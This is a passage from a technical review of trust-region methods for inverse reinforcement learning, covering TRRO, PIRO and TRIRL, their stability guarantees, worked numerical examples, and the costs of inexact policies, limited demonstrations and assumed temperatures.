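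An experiment in their appendix fits this conclusion. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and receives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. With two actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, C is about 111,374, whereas the surrogate can gain at most 20 per unit of ε. The agent trained with this C ended with a return of 19.1, roughly what random pushes achieve. A second agent, for which the program adjusted the coefficient between 0.001 and 10 during training, reached 313.6. The discounted returns were closer, at 7.1 and 10.0, because γ = 0.9 limits them to 10 however long a run lasts. The average KL divergence during training was 648.9 for the first agent and 226.3 for the second.

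Chen and colleagues conclude that C is too cautious in practice, and they attribute instability to its size. They report that the first agent improved a little, though slowly and unsteadily. An exact maximiser would not have improved at all. The agent probably improved because it used gradient steps. The first step away from the old reward has no penalty, but the next has an enormous one, which would push the reward back and forth. The second agent did much better, but its coefficient was always at least 11,000 times smaller than C, so Theorem 3 gives no guarantee for that run.

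### A penalty that allows progress

The theorem's inequality is correct but very loose. Its proof splits the gap between surrogate and objective into the extra reward that the new policy earns and the change in entropy. It bounds each separately, so the resulting bound doesn't account for the two parts nearly cancelling. Suppose the reward difference between L and R goes from 0.6 to 0.7, so that ε = 0.05. The learner's probability of choosing L rises from 64.6% to 66.8%. The new policy earns 0.01577 more reward than the old one and has 0.01464 less entropy, so the gap is only 0.00113. The two parts nearly cancel because the old policy already had the best balance of reward and entropy under a reward almost the same as the new one.

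One can instead calculate the gap exactly. The derivation below isn't in Chen and colleagues' paper, but it needs only their definitions and one of their lemmas. For the soft-optimal policy π_new of the new reward, V(s) = Q(s, a) − ln π_new(a | s) for every action, including those that π_old would choose. Following π_old through the environment and adding up the steps, as in the proof of the likelihood identity, gives

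soft-optimal value under r_new = E_old[Σₜ γᵗ (r_new(sₜ, aₜ) − ln π_new(aₜ | sₜ))]

The old policy's own return plus entropy under the new reward is the same sum with ln π_old in place of ln π_new. Subtracting one from the other leaves

ℓ_old(r_new) − ℓ(r_new) = E_old[Σₜ γᵗ KL(π_old(· | sₜ) ‖ π_new(· | sₜ))]

The surrogate's excess is therefore the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, summed over the states the old policy visits. This is close to the quantity TRPO limits, so the analogy between the two methods is stronger than it appears from Theorem 3.

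Chen and colleagues prove that changing the reward by at most ε changes the log-probability of any action by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If the log-probabilities under two policies never differ by more than c, the KL divergence between them is at most c²/2, which here is 2ε²/(1 − γ)². The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

ℓ(r_new) ≥ ℓ_old(r_new) − 2ε² / (1 − γ)³

This bound contains neither R nor the number of actions. It also covers continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, for which C would be infinite. Applying Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, directly to the change in the Q-values reduces the penalty to a quarter of its size, ε²/(2(1 − γ)³).

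The table compares these penalties for L and R, starting from rewards of zero. Here γ = 0, and C assumes that R = 1.

| ε | Surrogate's gain | True gain | Surrogate's excess | 2ε² | ε²/2 | Cε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 2.52 |
| 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.044 | 0.180 | 0.045 | 5.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.190 | 0.170 | 0.720 | 0.180 | 10.06 |

With the penalty 2ε², the guaranteed gain is largest at ε = 0.15, where it is 0.090 − 0.045 = 0.045 and the true gain is 0.079. With the penalty ε²/2, the guaranteed gain is largest at ε = 0.60, where it is 0.180 and the true gain is 0.190. No reward can gain more than 0.193, so one update using the sharper bound achieves nearly all of the possible improvement.

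The guarantee is less useful for longer tasks. Let g be the sum of the absolute differences between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures over all state-action pairs. If the reward is a table, the sharper bound gives ε = g(1 − γ)³ and a guaranteed gain of g²(1 − γ)³/2 per update. This is positive until the learner matches the expert, so the repaired procedure can't stall as TRRO does. But with γ = 0.99, g is at most 200, so the guaranteed gain is at most 0.02. Suppose the task offers two actions in each state and the expert almost always chooses the same one in a given state. A learner that chooses between them with equal probability would start about 69 below the best log-likelihood. At 0.02 per update, it would need more than 3,400 updates to reach the best value, each with its own inner loop. Actual gains can be much larger than the guaranteed ones, which is a good reason to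 relax the penalty in practice.

### Small gradient steps have the same guarantee

The quadratic bound shows that gradient steps on the reward can be guaranteed to improve the likelihood, provided that the steps are short enough and the policy is exact. Chen and colleagues hold that gradient steps cannot rigorously ensure this, so TRRO's reward update avoids them. For a tabular reward, the sum of the squared changes is at least ε², so the bound still holds with that sum in place of ε². Maximising the penalised surrogate then gives a plain gradient step, with a step size of (1 − γ)³ under the sharper bound. Any positive step size below 2(1 − γ)³ raises the likelihood, unless the gradient is zero.

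This is an instance of a textbook result about functions whose gradient changes no faster than a known rate. *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods*, from a set of university lecture notes, gives the reciprocal of that rate as the best fixed step size for the standard worst-case bounds, and here the reciprocal is (1 − γ)³. For L and R, the limit on the step size is 2. The updates in the dual ascent table had a step size of 1, and each one raised the likelihood. The step of size 10 that lowered the likelihood was far above the limit.

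A neural network complicates this, because its output doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. If the network's gradients are bounded and change smoothly, which Zeng and colleagues assume for ML-IRL, the same argument holds with a smaller step size that also depends on the network. That step size is hard to find in advance. A common solution, mentioned in the lecture notes, is backtracking, where the algorithm tries a step, checks the objective and shortens the step if the objective got worse. In IRL, each check would require running the inner loop again.

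Chen and colleagues describe TRRO as, to their knowledge, the first formal stability guarantee for IRL. Diwan and colleagues credit classical dual ascent with steady improvement too, and with short enough steps it has the guarantee and also makes progress. TRRO's corollary also needs an exact policy in every round, so it doesn't avoid the inner loop. Chen and colleagues cite earlier control methods that keep learning stable with trust regions or with Lyapunov functions from stability theory. They set these methods apart because they need to know the system's dynamics and use second-order optimisation. That distinction is fair, but it makes the claim to be first much narrower. They also quote Zeng and colleagues' convergence theorem, which guarantees progress over the run as a whole but not at any single update.

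TRRO does add an explicit bound for a single update, which holds for any bounded reward model, including a neural network, and doesn't require knowledge of the dynamics. With a quadratic penalty, such a bound could reduce how often the learner runs the inner loop. Plain dual ascent takes one reward step per inner loop, but the learner could run the loop once, take many gradient steps on the reward network against the same policy, and stop when the penalty outweighs the gain.

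### PIRO

PIRO is the version that Chen and colleagues ran on their benchmarks, where they report higher scores than ML-IRL's on every task. It starts with demonstrations, a reward network and a policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Train the policy for k rounds on the current reward with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy and works with continuous actions. Each round begins from the previous policy.
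2. Draw a batch of state-action pairs from the demonstrations, and run the policy to collect a set of its own.
3. Estimate the gradient of the penalised surrogate. This is the average reward gradient on the expert's pairs, minus the average on the learner's pairs, minus μ times the gradient of a distance between the new and old rewards.
4. Take a gradient step on the reward. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been n reward steps.
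5. Adjust μ according to the distance the reward has moved, and make the new reward the old one.

The theorem requires an exactly soft-optimal policy for the current reward, but the policy from Step 1 is only roughly soft-optimal, so the surrogate no longer touches the likelihood at the old reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PIRO's stability also depends on a stable policy optimiser. The theorem also assumes an entropy weight of 1, while the experiments use 0.2. At the lower weight, the same change in reward moves the policy further, and the quadratic bound on the surrogate's excess becomes five times as large.

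The distance in step 3 replaces the largest change at any pair, which is awkward to differentiate and impossible to compute when there are infinitely many pairs:

distance = √(Σ (r_old(s, a) − r_new(s, a))²), summed over the sampled pairs

The distance grows with the number of pairs in the sample. With 512 pairs, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a typical change of 0.022 per pair. The distance ignores pairs outside the sample, where the reward may change by any amount. It also measures only change, so it does not discourage a large reward that stays the same, although Chen and colleagues suggest that it discourages large rewards.

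Step 5 multiplies μ by y if the distance exceeds a target by more than a factor x, and divides μ by y if the distance falls short of the target by more than that factor. The experiments use a target of 0.5 and set both x and y to 1.5, so the penalty grows when the distance is above 0.75 and shrinks when it is below 0.33. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) describes a PPO variant with a similar rule, which adjusts a penalty coefficient to reach a target KL divergence. PIRO's rule acts only after the reward has moved. If a step was too long, the rule increases the penalty on the next update but doesn't undo the step, and it never checks whether the likelihood rose.

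The square root in the distance also reintroduces the problem with Theorem 3. For L and R, starting from rewards of zero, the surrogate gains 0.6ε and the distance is √2 · ε, so the penalised surrogate is (0.6 − 1.414μ)ε, which is linear in ε. If μ is above 0.424, the best choice is not to move. If μ is below 0.424, the penalised surrogate increases without bound as ε grows, so the penalty sets no limit. The problem is milder in real runs because they take only a few small gradient steps, but then the learning rate and the number of steps set the limit. Leaving out the square root would fix this, because the penalised surrogate would be 0.6ε − 2με², which has its maximum at a definite step size, ε = 0.15/μ, for any positive μ.

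### One reward step per iteration

Chen and colleagues list k = 1 and n = 1 for all nine benchmark tasks. Each iteration computes only one reward gradient, and it does so while the new reward still equals the old one, so the distance between them is zero. If the distance includes a square root, it has no derivative at that point, and the natural value to use is zero. Without the square root, the derivative is exactly zero. In both cases the penalty contributes nothing to the gradient, whatever μ is, and the reward takes the same plain gradient step as it would without a trust region. The rule in step 5 would still raise and lower μ, but μ would never affect an update.

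Chen and colleagues write that PIRO reduces to the general non-adversarial scheme when k and n are one and μ is zero. If the penalty's derivative is zero at the starting point, μ does not need to be zero. The learning rate, which was 0.0001 on most tasks, would then be what limits the reward step in the benchmark runs, and something other than the penalty would have to explain PIRO's lead over ML-IRL.

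Their sensitivity tests are consistent with this reading. They varied x and y between 1 and 2 and the target distance between 0.1 and 1, and found little effect on performance. They take this as evidence that PIRO is robust to these settings. It may be, but a penalty that is never active would give the same result.

The running code could differ from the printed algorithm, for example by comparing the new reward with one from several iterations earlier. The front page of the released code, *PIRO*, lists separate training scripts for PIRO and ML-IRL. It credits ML-IRL for the program's structure and mentions "significant modifications" but does not describe the reward update. Two experiments would show whether the penalty matters. One would run the same program with μ fixed at zero. The other would run it with ten or more reward steps per iteration, where the penalty takes effect from the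 second step on.

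## Can limiting the policy step make the reward update safe?

Chen and colleagues tried to stabilise training by limiting how far each update moves the reward. Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning (TRIRL), which Diwan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, instead limits how far the policy moves. It then shortens the reward step so that the new policy is soft-optimal for the new reward.

### Moving the reward towards the density ratio

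TRIRL's objective weighs the policy's entropy against its distance from the expert:

max over π:  (entropy of π) − β · KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E)

The KL divergence is averaged over the learner's visits, and β sets how much matching the expert counts. At the solution π*, the reward that makes the policy soft-optimal is

r*(s, a) = β ln(ρ_E(s, a) / ρ_π*(s, a))

This formula can't be used directly, because it contains the policy we are looking for. In 2016 Oleg Arenz, who is also an author of TRIRL, and two colleagues used the current policy's visits instead and moved the reward part of the way:

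r_new = (1 − ε) · r_old + ε · β ln(ρ_E / ρ_old)

The update changes the reward at each state-action pair, whereas an ordinary gradient step would change a model's parameters. Diwan and colleagues report that the update is several orders of magnitude more efficient than following the gradient. One likely reason is that it can make large changes even at rarely visited pairs. If the expert visits a pair once in 1,000 steps and the learner once in 10,000, the frequencies differ by only 0.0009, but the log of their ratio is 2.3.

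The 2016 method computed the ratio in closed form, which required a linear approximation of the environment and a bell-shaped expert distribution. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Distribution Matching*, a short paper from the same line of research, and TRIRL both estimate the ratio with a classifier instead.

In the example with actions L and R, β is 4, ε is 0.25, the reward starts at zero, and the learner starts by picking each action half the time. The log ratios are ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for L and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for R. Because ε · β is 1, these are also the new rewards. They differ by 1.386, so a full inner loop would bring the learner to picking L 80% of the time.

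It wouldn't stay there. At 80% the log ratios are zero, and the next update would shrink the reward. The process can rest only where the reward difference d equals both the learner's log-odds and β times the remaining log ratio, which gives

d = 1.386 · β / (1 + β)

For β = 4 this is 1.109, and the learner picks L 75.2% of the time, less often than the expert because of the entropy term. With β = 200, near the low end of what Diwan and colleagues found to work well, the learner picks L 79.9% of the time at the resting point, so the shortfall hardly matters in practice. Unlike GAIL's reward, this one also doesn't vanish, because β multiplies the small log ratio that remains.

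Diwan and colleagues prove that a small enough step along the reward update improves the dual of the objective, a function of the reward alone that training should lower. The slope of the dual along the update is proportional to the sum of two KL divergences, which is 0.223 + 0.193 = 0.416 in the first round for L and R. The result holds until the process reaches its resting point, because the sum is positive until then. The proof doesn't give a size for the step.

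### A limited policy is optimal for a smaller step

The update assumes that the current policy is soft-optimal for the current reward, which normally requires an inner loop. TRIRL treats the updated reward, r̃, as provisional and looks for the best policy near the old one. It maximises

(expected r̃) + (entropy of π) − η · KL(π ‖ π_old)

The multiplier η is the price of moving away from the old policy. One can choose it directly, or set a limit on the average KL divergence and let η be whatever price keeps the policy within it. Lemma 3.1 and Theorem 3.2 in the paper show that the resulting policy is fully optimal for a different reward. The argument has four steps:

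1. The penalty equals η times the policy's entropy plus η times its average of ln π_old. The objective is therefore (1 + η) · entropy plus the average of r̃ + η ln π_old.
2. Dividing by 1 + η does not change which policy is best. That policy is soft-optimal for the reward r̃/(1 + η) + η ln π_old/(1 + η), which is Lemma 3.1.
3. The old policy was soft-optimal for r_old, so ln π_old equals r_old + γV(s′) − V(s) on average over next states. The V terms are potential shaping, and dropping them leaves the policy unchanged.
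4. What remains is (r̃ + η · r_old)/(1 + η), a weighted average of the provisional and old rewards. Since r̃ was a step of size ε from r_old, the average is a step of size ε/(1 + η) in the same direction. This is Theorem 3.2.

With η = 1 in the example, the limited policy picks L with probability 2/3. The corrected step is 0.125, which gives rewards of 0.235 for L and −0.458 for R. These rewards differ by ln 2, or about 0.693, and the soft-optimal policy for that difference picks L with probability exactly 2/3. The table shows how the process continues.

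| Round | Provisional difference | Share of L after a full inner loop | Corrected difference | Limited policy's share of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 80.0% | 0.693 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 1.213 | 77.1% | 0.953 | 72.2% |
| 3 | 1.148 | 75.9% | 1.051 | 74.1% |
| Limit | 1.109 | 75.2% | 1.109 | 75.2% |

The four steps don't depend on where the provisional reward comes from, so the same correction would work for a step along the likelihood gradient.

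The theorem saves less computation than it may seem to. If η is fixed in advance, taking the smaller reward step first and then running a complete inner loop would give the same policy and reward under exact optimisation. The limited policy step still requires solving a reinforcement learning problem over the whole task, but the solution lies close to the old policy, so a learner that starts there may need only a few updates. A limit on the KL divergence also sets the length of the reward step automatically, since η rises when the provisional reward would move the policy further.

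### How small is small enough?

A smaller step can still be unsafe. With β = 100, ε = 0.5 and η = 1, the corrected step from zero reward is 0.25, and the rewards become 11.75 for L and −22.91 for R. The learner then almost always picks L. For a single decision, the dual is V + β ln Σ ρ_E exp(−r/β). It should fall, but it rises from 0.693 to 7.96. Theorem 3.2 still holds because the policy is soft-optimal for this bad reward.

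One can calculate a safe step, although Diwan and colleagues don't. The KL divergence between two policies' visits is at most the divergence between their whole trajectories, which adds up the policies' differences over all steps. With averages taken over the new policy's visits, scaled to sum to one, this gives

objective(π) ≥ (entropy of π) + β · E[ln(ρ_E / ρ_old)] − (β / (1 − γ)) · KL(π ‖ π_old)

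The two sides are equal at the old policy, so a policy that raises the right-hand side also raises the objective. The right-hand side is TRIRL's limited problem with ε = 1 and η = β/(1 − γ). A larger penalty keeps the inequality true, so improvement is certain whenever

ε / (1 + η) ≤ (1 − γ) / (β + 1 − γ)

This result assumes exact ratios and exact policies. For L and R with β = 4, the limit is 0.2, and the table's step of 0.125 is within it. With γ = 0.99 and β = 200, the limit is 0.00005, so η would have to be about 12,000 at ε = 0.6. Diwan and colleagues start η between 60 and 100 in the version of TRIRL where the user sets it. The bound covers the worst case, so their runs may still improve steadily, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

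The factor of 1/(1 − γ) also matters for Arenz and Neumann's guarantee for policy steps of any size. Their penalty on moving away from the old policy has a weight of one, which is enough for a single decision but can fail in longer tasks. Suppose L and R lead to different states where the agent then stays, γ is 0.99, and the learner picks L 60% of the time. The penalty applies to one choice, but that choice determines 99% of the discounted visits. The best policy for their objective almost always picks L, which raises the divergence from the expert from 0.105 to 0.223. With a penalty 100 times as heavy, the learner picks L exactly 80% of the time, matching the expert. Their conclusion that AIRL doesn't need small policy steps therefore doesn't hold in general.

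A hard limit on the KL divergence protects the learner in a different way. In the failed example with β = 100, a limit of 0.057 would raise η to 99 and stop the learner at 2/3, with the same corrected rewards, 0.235 and −0.458. However, this limit may not prevent overshooting near the resting point. A learner at 79.6%, just short of the resting point of 79.8%, would jump to 87.2% without reaching the limit. A limit of 0.005 would still let the learner overshoot, but would hold the jump to about 4 percentage points.

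This may explain why TRIRL's results depend so little on its other settings. When Diwan and colleagues varied ε from 0.01 to 0.99 on the simulated ant, the average return stayed between 95% and 102% of the expert's. Varying β from 10 to 100,000 gave 94% to 101%. If the policy limit determines the step in most rounds, η cancels most of the change in ε or β.

### The working system

Diwan and colleagues tested the exact procedure only in a small grid world, where they could calculate the density ratio and solve each limited problem completely. The divergence from the expert fell steadily, and the learner recovered the expert's policy and a reward that matched the expert's apart from the usual ambiguity. For robots, they had to approximate each part of the procedure.

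The theorem assumes the exact density ratio, but TRIRL estimates it with a classifier. Any error in the classifier's log-odds is multiplied by β and added to the reward.

The reward is then a weighted sum of the log-odds of every classifier trained so far. Storing them all would take too much memory, so TRIRL keeps roughly the last 100 in a buffer and fits one network to the older part of the reward. Diwan and colleagues argue that the fitting errors hardly matter because the weight of old terms shrinks exponentially. But the rate depends on η. With ε = 0.6 and η = 80, each round keeps 99.3% of the old reward, so the fitted network would still have 48% of its weight after 100 rounds. Their tests are more reassuring, since TRIRL beat GAIL on three locomotion tasks even with a single classifier in the buffer, though larger buffers made training more stable. On the ant, going from 1 to 100 classifiers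 raised the running time from 71 to 82 seconds per million steps, compared with 51 for GAIL.

A projection layer enforces the policy limit. The policy network outputs a bell-shaped distribution over actions, and the layer moves its mean and spread back towards those of the old policy until both are within their limits. If the network's mean is at four times the permitted KL divergence, the layer moves it halfway back, and the multiplier is 1. The layer limits the divergence in every state, whereas the theorem limits only the average over states. The layer's multiplier also measures how much less the network's output would need correcting if the limit were loosened slightly, while the theorem's measures how much the reinforcement learning objective would improve. The two multipliers agree in special cases, such as a single decision where the network outputs the policy that would be best without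 the limit and keeps the old spread.

The layer gives each state its own multiplier, but the theorem requires a single one, so TRIRL uses the largest in the batch. This makes the reward step smaller than most states require. Suppose the multiplier for the choice between L and R is 1, but another state in the batch has a multiplier of 3. The reward step is then 0.0625, for which the soft-optimal policy picks L 58.6% of the time. The actual policy already picks L 66.7% of the time, so the reward update is more cautious but leaves the policy no longer optimal for the new reward.

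Finally, a limited number of PPO updates only approximates the exact solution of the limited problem, so the next round starts from a policy that doesn't quite fit its reward. Lemma 3.1 implies that even an exact solution would carry over a fraction η/(1 + η) of that mismatch, which is half for η = 1 and 98.8% for η = 80. A tight limit therefore slows the correction of existing errors, even though it prevents large new ones.

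### Why an accurate classifier helps

An almost perfect classifier makes GAIL's reward flat or extreme. TRIRL uses the log-odds only to choose the direction of a step, and the policy limit controls the step's length. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives log-odds for L and R that are ten times too large, at 4.70 and −9.16. With a limit of 0.057, η rises from 1 to 19. The learner still stops at 2/3, and the corrected rewards are the same as before.

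This cancellation works only for errors that scale all the log-odds equally. A classifier that exaggerates the log-odds more for some pairs than for others still distorts the direction.

Diwan and colleagues varied the number of classifier updates per policy update from 0.1 to 20 on the ant task. TRIRL's return stayed high throughout, while GAIL's was very sensitive to the ratio. They ran this test on only one task, and all the classifiers had a small gradient penalty, which discouraged sharp boundaries even in the most heavily trained ones. In their main experiments, they gave TRIRL's classifier 20 to 30 gradient steps per round and found that adversarial methods needed only about 3 to 10.

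### Where the gain comes from

TRIRL matched or beat the baselines on most benchmark tasks, but its projection layer is a strong policy optimiser in its own right and might explain those results. To check, Diwan and colleagues also added the layer to GAIL. On the five simulated locomotion tasks, GAIL with the layer performed poorly compared with TRIRL. Limiting the policy step well is therefore not enough when the reward is still a discriminator's latest output.

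They also removed the reward correction by setting η to zero in the reward step while keeping the policy limit. This version did poorly too, as did one without the projection layer. Replacing the layer with a simple penalty on the KL divergence worked fairly well on these five tasks but badly on a more complex humanoid robot. Giving each state its own reward step, with multipliers recalculated for past policies, usually brought no significant gain. Fitting a network to the older part of the reward also made little difference.

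Diwan and colleagues attribute TRIRL's advantage to its explicit optimisation of the dual. The comparison without the correction supports this, but removing the correction has two effects. The reward no longer fits the policy, and it loses its old value much faster. After five rounds, an uncorrected reward with ε = 0.6 keeps only 1% of its old value, while a corrected one with η = 80 keeps 96%. Some of the gain could therefore come from averaging many classifiers over a long period. An uncorrected version with a small fixed step, such as 0.007, would separate the two explanations, but the published ablations do not include one.

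### Earlier limits on the policy

The original GAIL algorithm used a trust region. Ho and Ermon took the idea from an earlier algorithm by Ho and colleagues, which fitted a new cost function in each round and then took a TRPO step that limited the average KL divergence over the sampled states. In GAIL, however, the size of the policy step does not affect the reward, and the next classifier still evaluates only the latest learner.

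*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) keeps the learner close to a fixed baseline policy. The method looks for the trajectory distribution closest to the baseline's that roughly matches the expert's feature totals. The solution multiplies each trajectory's baseline probability by the exponential of its reward. Reweighting a fixed set of recorded trajectories therefore gives an estimate of the gradient without an inner loop. In a grid world with 2,500 states, ten random trajectories and ten demonstrations were enough to learn a reward similar to the expert's.

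However, the learned reward depends on the baseline. The reward difference is 1.386 if the baseline picks L half the time, but only 0.539 if it picks L 70% of the time, because the baseline already accounts for part of the preference. TRIRL's penalty has the same effect within each round, and step 3 of the proof removes this effect by turning ln π_old back into the old reward. The 2011 method also relies on features chosen by hand. Because it reweights whole trajectories, in random environments it can treat lucky outcomes as choices, as Ziebart's 2008 formula does.

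*Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) presents the earlier method that comes closest to a full guarantee. It also penalises the distance from the previous solution, but it chooses the reward for the policy that the step is about to reach. In a simplified version of the choice between L and R, without entropy, the reward difference d lies between −1 and 1, and each step moves the learner's share of L by 0.08 · d. If d is the worst case for the old policy, a learner at 70% moves to 78%, then alternates between 86% and 78%. If d has to be a worst case for the new policy, the learner moves to 78% and then to 80%, where it matches the expert and stays. The second step uses d = 0.25, which is valid because every d is equally bad for a learner that matches the expert.

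TRIRL measures its density ratio on the old policy, so it can still overshoot in the first way. Viano and colleagues avoid the alternation by solving one smooth concave problem for both the reward and the Q-function. They also bound how errors in solving that problem affect the final policy. Their explicit convergence rates apply when the transition probabilities are linear in known features. The guarantee covers the learner's performance, so it doesn't establish that the recovered reward is the expert's.

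## How much do the shared approximations cost?

The stability guarantees for TRRO and TRIRL assume an exactly soft-optimal policy and exact knowledge of the expert's visit frequencies. Treating the recovered reward as the expert's own also requires assuming that the expert behaves as the soft-optimal model predicts. No running system meets these conditions, whether it trains a discriminator or maximises a likelihood.

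### A policy that lags behind the reward

The exact likelihood gradient compares the expert with the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. A system that cuts its inner loop short compares the expert with whatever policy it has reached. If the reward is a table, the resulting bias at each state-action pair is

bias(s, a) = (soft-optimal policy's visits) − (current policy's visits)

Suppose the reward difference between L and R is 0.6. The soft-optimal policy picks L 64.6% of the time, but the learner has only reached 60%. The correct gradient for L is 0.8 − 0.646 = 0.154, while the system computes 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20. The resulting step is 30% too long but in the right direction. Near the solution, the direction can also be wrong. If the reward difference is 1.386 and the learner picks L 75% of the time, the correct gradient is zero, but the computed gradient of 0.05 pushes the reward difference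 past its correct value.

If the policy optimiser permanently falls short of the soft-optimal policy, the learned reward becomes too large to compensate, whereas a temporary overshoot in the reward disappears once the policy catches up. Suppose the optimiser stops at 90% of the soft-optimal log-odds. The reward stops changing when the learner picks L 80% of the time, which requires a reward difference of 1.386/0.9 = 1.540 instead of 1.386. The learner then matches the expert exactly, so its performance doesn't reveal the error. A new agent that fully optimised this reward would pick L 82% of the time.

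The lag comes from changes in the reward, so it disappears only if the reward settles. Zeng and colleagues use only one trajectory each from the expert and the learner per step, so even when the learner matches the expert, the two choose differently in 32% of rounds, and each time the reward moves by a full step. This is why their convergence theorem for ML-IRL requires smaller reward steps for longer runs.

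That theorem also assumes exact long-run values Q. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and estimates Q with a two-layer neural network. In the paper's nested algorithm, the number of Q updates per reward step grows by one each round, and the bound on the average policy error shrinks as K^(−1/4) over K rounds. In its single-loop algorithm, which makes one Q update per reward step, the bound shrinks as K^(−1/8). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many rounds with the nested algorithm and 256 times as many with the single-loop one. However, the nested algorithm's later rounds are longer, so 16 times as many rounds contain about 256 times as many Q updates, and the algorithm has no real advantage.

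Both bounds also include an error from the network's finite width, which remains however long training lasts. Halving this error can take a network 16 times as wide. The experiments used layers of only 64 units, and ten episodes of policy training per reward step instead of a single update, so we can infer little about those runs from the theorem.

### Too few demonstrations

Even a perfect optimiser can fit only the choices in the data. The table shows what ten choices by the 80% expert would imply. The last column subtracts a penalty of d²/8 from the total log-likelihood, where d is the reward difference.

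| Choices of L out of ten | Probability | Estimated difference | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 30% | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 27% | 2.20 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 11% | infinite | 2.65 |

The penalty makes every estimate finite and brings the high ones closer to the truth, but it lowers the estimate that was already right. This bias shrinks as data accumulate. With 1,000 choices, 800 of them L, the penalty changes the estimate only from 1.386 to 1.384.

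The standard error of the estimated difference after n choices is about 1/√(0.16n), where 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2. That is 0.25 for 100 choices and 0.025 for 10,000. If the expert picked L 99% of the time, the standard error for 100 choices would be about 1.0, so the size of a nearly deterministic expert's preference is hard to measure even though the expert is easy to copy.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for longer tasks. With n expert trajectories, the squared error in the reward's weights and the excess KL divergence both shrink as 1/n. The excess KL divergence measures how much worse the learner reproduces the expert's trajectories than it would with the best reward in the class. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only as 1/√n, so cutting the bound tenfold took a hundred times as much data rather than ten times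 as much.

The theorem requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known, bounded features, with bounded weights. The objective must also curve in every direction, meaning that any change in the weights changes the soft-optimal behaviour. For L and R, the curvature is 0.16 for the 80% expert and 0.0099 for the 99% expert. The smaller the curvature, the more trajectories are needed before the bound applies. The theorem doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state, or the expert to fit the model. But if the expert doesn't fit, the estimate converges to the best-fitting reward in the class, which may not be the expert's. When the expert fits the model and transitions are deterministic, a lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

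When transitions are random, the min-max and likelihood objectives agree on average but differ on finite data. Suppose an action leads to state C half the time, but reaches it 70% of the time in the demonstrations. The min-max objective compares recorded visits with expected ones, so it tends to raise the reward in C, even though the extra visits were due to chance. The likelihood avoids this error because it scores only the expert's choices, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with random transitions it is no longer concave in general, even for linear rewards. They leave open whether any practical algorithm can use the data as efficiently as possible in this case. ML-IRL is named after maximum likelihood, but its update subtracts the learner's visits from the recorded ones, so with a fixed set of demonstrations it follows the min-max objective.

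The finite-data result of Zhang and colleagues is less convincing. The number of demonstrations it requires falls with the square of the network's width, because the proof assumes that the range of possible returns shrinks as the network gets wider. For γ = 0.99, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, a network with 3,000 hidden units would need less than one demonstration.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* separates the sources of error in GenPQR, which first estimates the expert's policy and then computes a reward:

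reward error ≤ √C₁ · [error in Q + (1 + γ√C₂ / (1 − γ)) · error in ln π_E]

C₁ is the largest ratio between the reference distribution's probability of an action and the expert's. C₂ is C₁ multiplied by two similar ratios for states, so it is at least as large as C₁. At best, both equal 1, and the bound still multiplies the error in the log-probabilities by 100 when γ = 0.99. If the user fixes the reward of R and the expert picks R 20% of the time, C₁ is 5 and C₂ is at least 5. The bound then multiplies the error in Q by 2.2 and the error in the log-probabilities by at least about 500. If the expert picks R 1% of the time, these factors rise to 10 and at least 9,900.

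DeepPQR, GenPQR's predecessor, learns its value function only from transitions that follow one "anchor" action with a known reward, so it can become less accurate when that action is rare. In a simulation with 2,500 trajectories, going from 5 actions to 40 reduced the number of such transitions from about 6,400 to 800, and DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4. GenPQR uses the transitions of every action, and its error stayed below 0.5. In a separate test with 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories that recorded outcomes but not actions reduced GenPQR's error from 0.443 to 0.210.

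### An assumed temperature

The weight on entropy, also called the temperature, sets the scale of the reward, and the learner can't infer it from the expert's choices. If the learner assumes a weight of 0.2 instead of 1, the recovered reward difference between L and R shrinks from 1.386 to 0.277.

This error is often harmless, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies. It matters when someone combines the recovered reward with another quantity. If an engineer adds a safety penalty of 0.5 to L, L still scores 0.886 higher than R under the first reward, but R scores 0.223 higher than L under the second. The scale also matters if a new agent uses a different entropy weight. With a weight of 1, an agent trained on the second reward, where the original difference is 0.277, picks L only 57% of the time.

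Using a single weight also means treating the expert as equally careful everywhere. If the expert is tired or rushed in some states, the choices there are noisier, and the learner infers weaker preferences in those states. This changes the relative sizes of rewards, so rescaling can't undo it.

### States that nobody visits

If neither the expert nor the learner visits a state-action pair, the reward gradient for that pair is zero. A reward table keeps its starting value there, but a neural network's value drifts as a side effect of training on other pairs.

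Learners that can act in the environment correct some of these errors. If the network gives an unvisited state too high a reward, the learner tends to go there, and the next reward step lowers the reward because the expert doesn't go there. But the learner has to find the state first, and a reward that is too low keeps it away. A learner with only recorded data gets no such correction.

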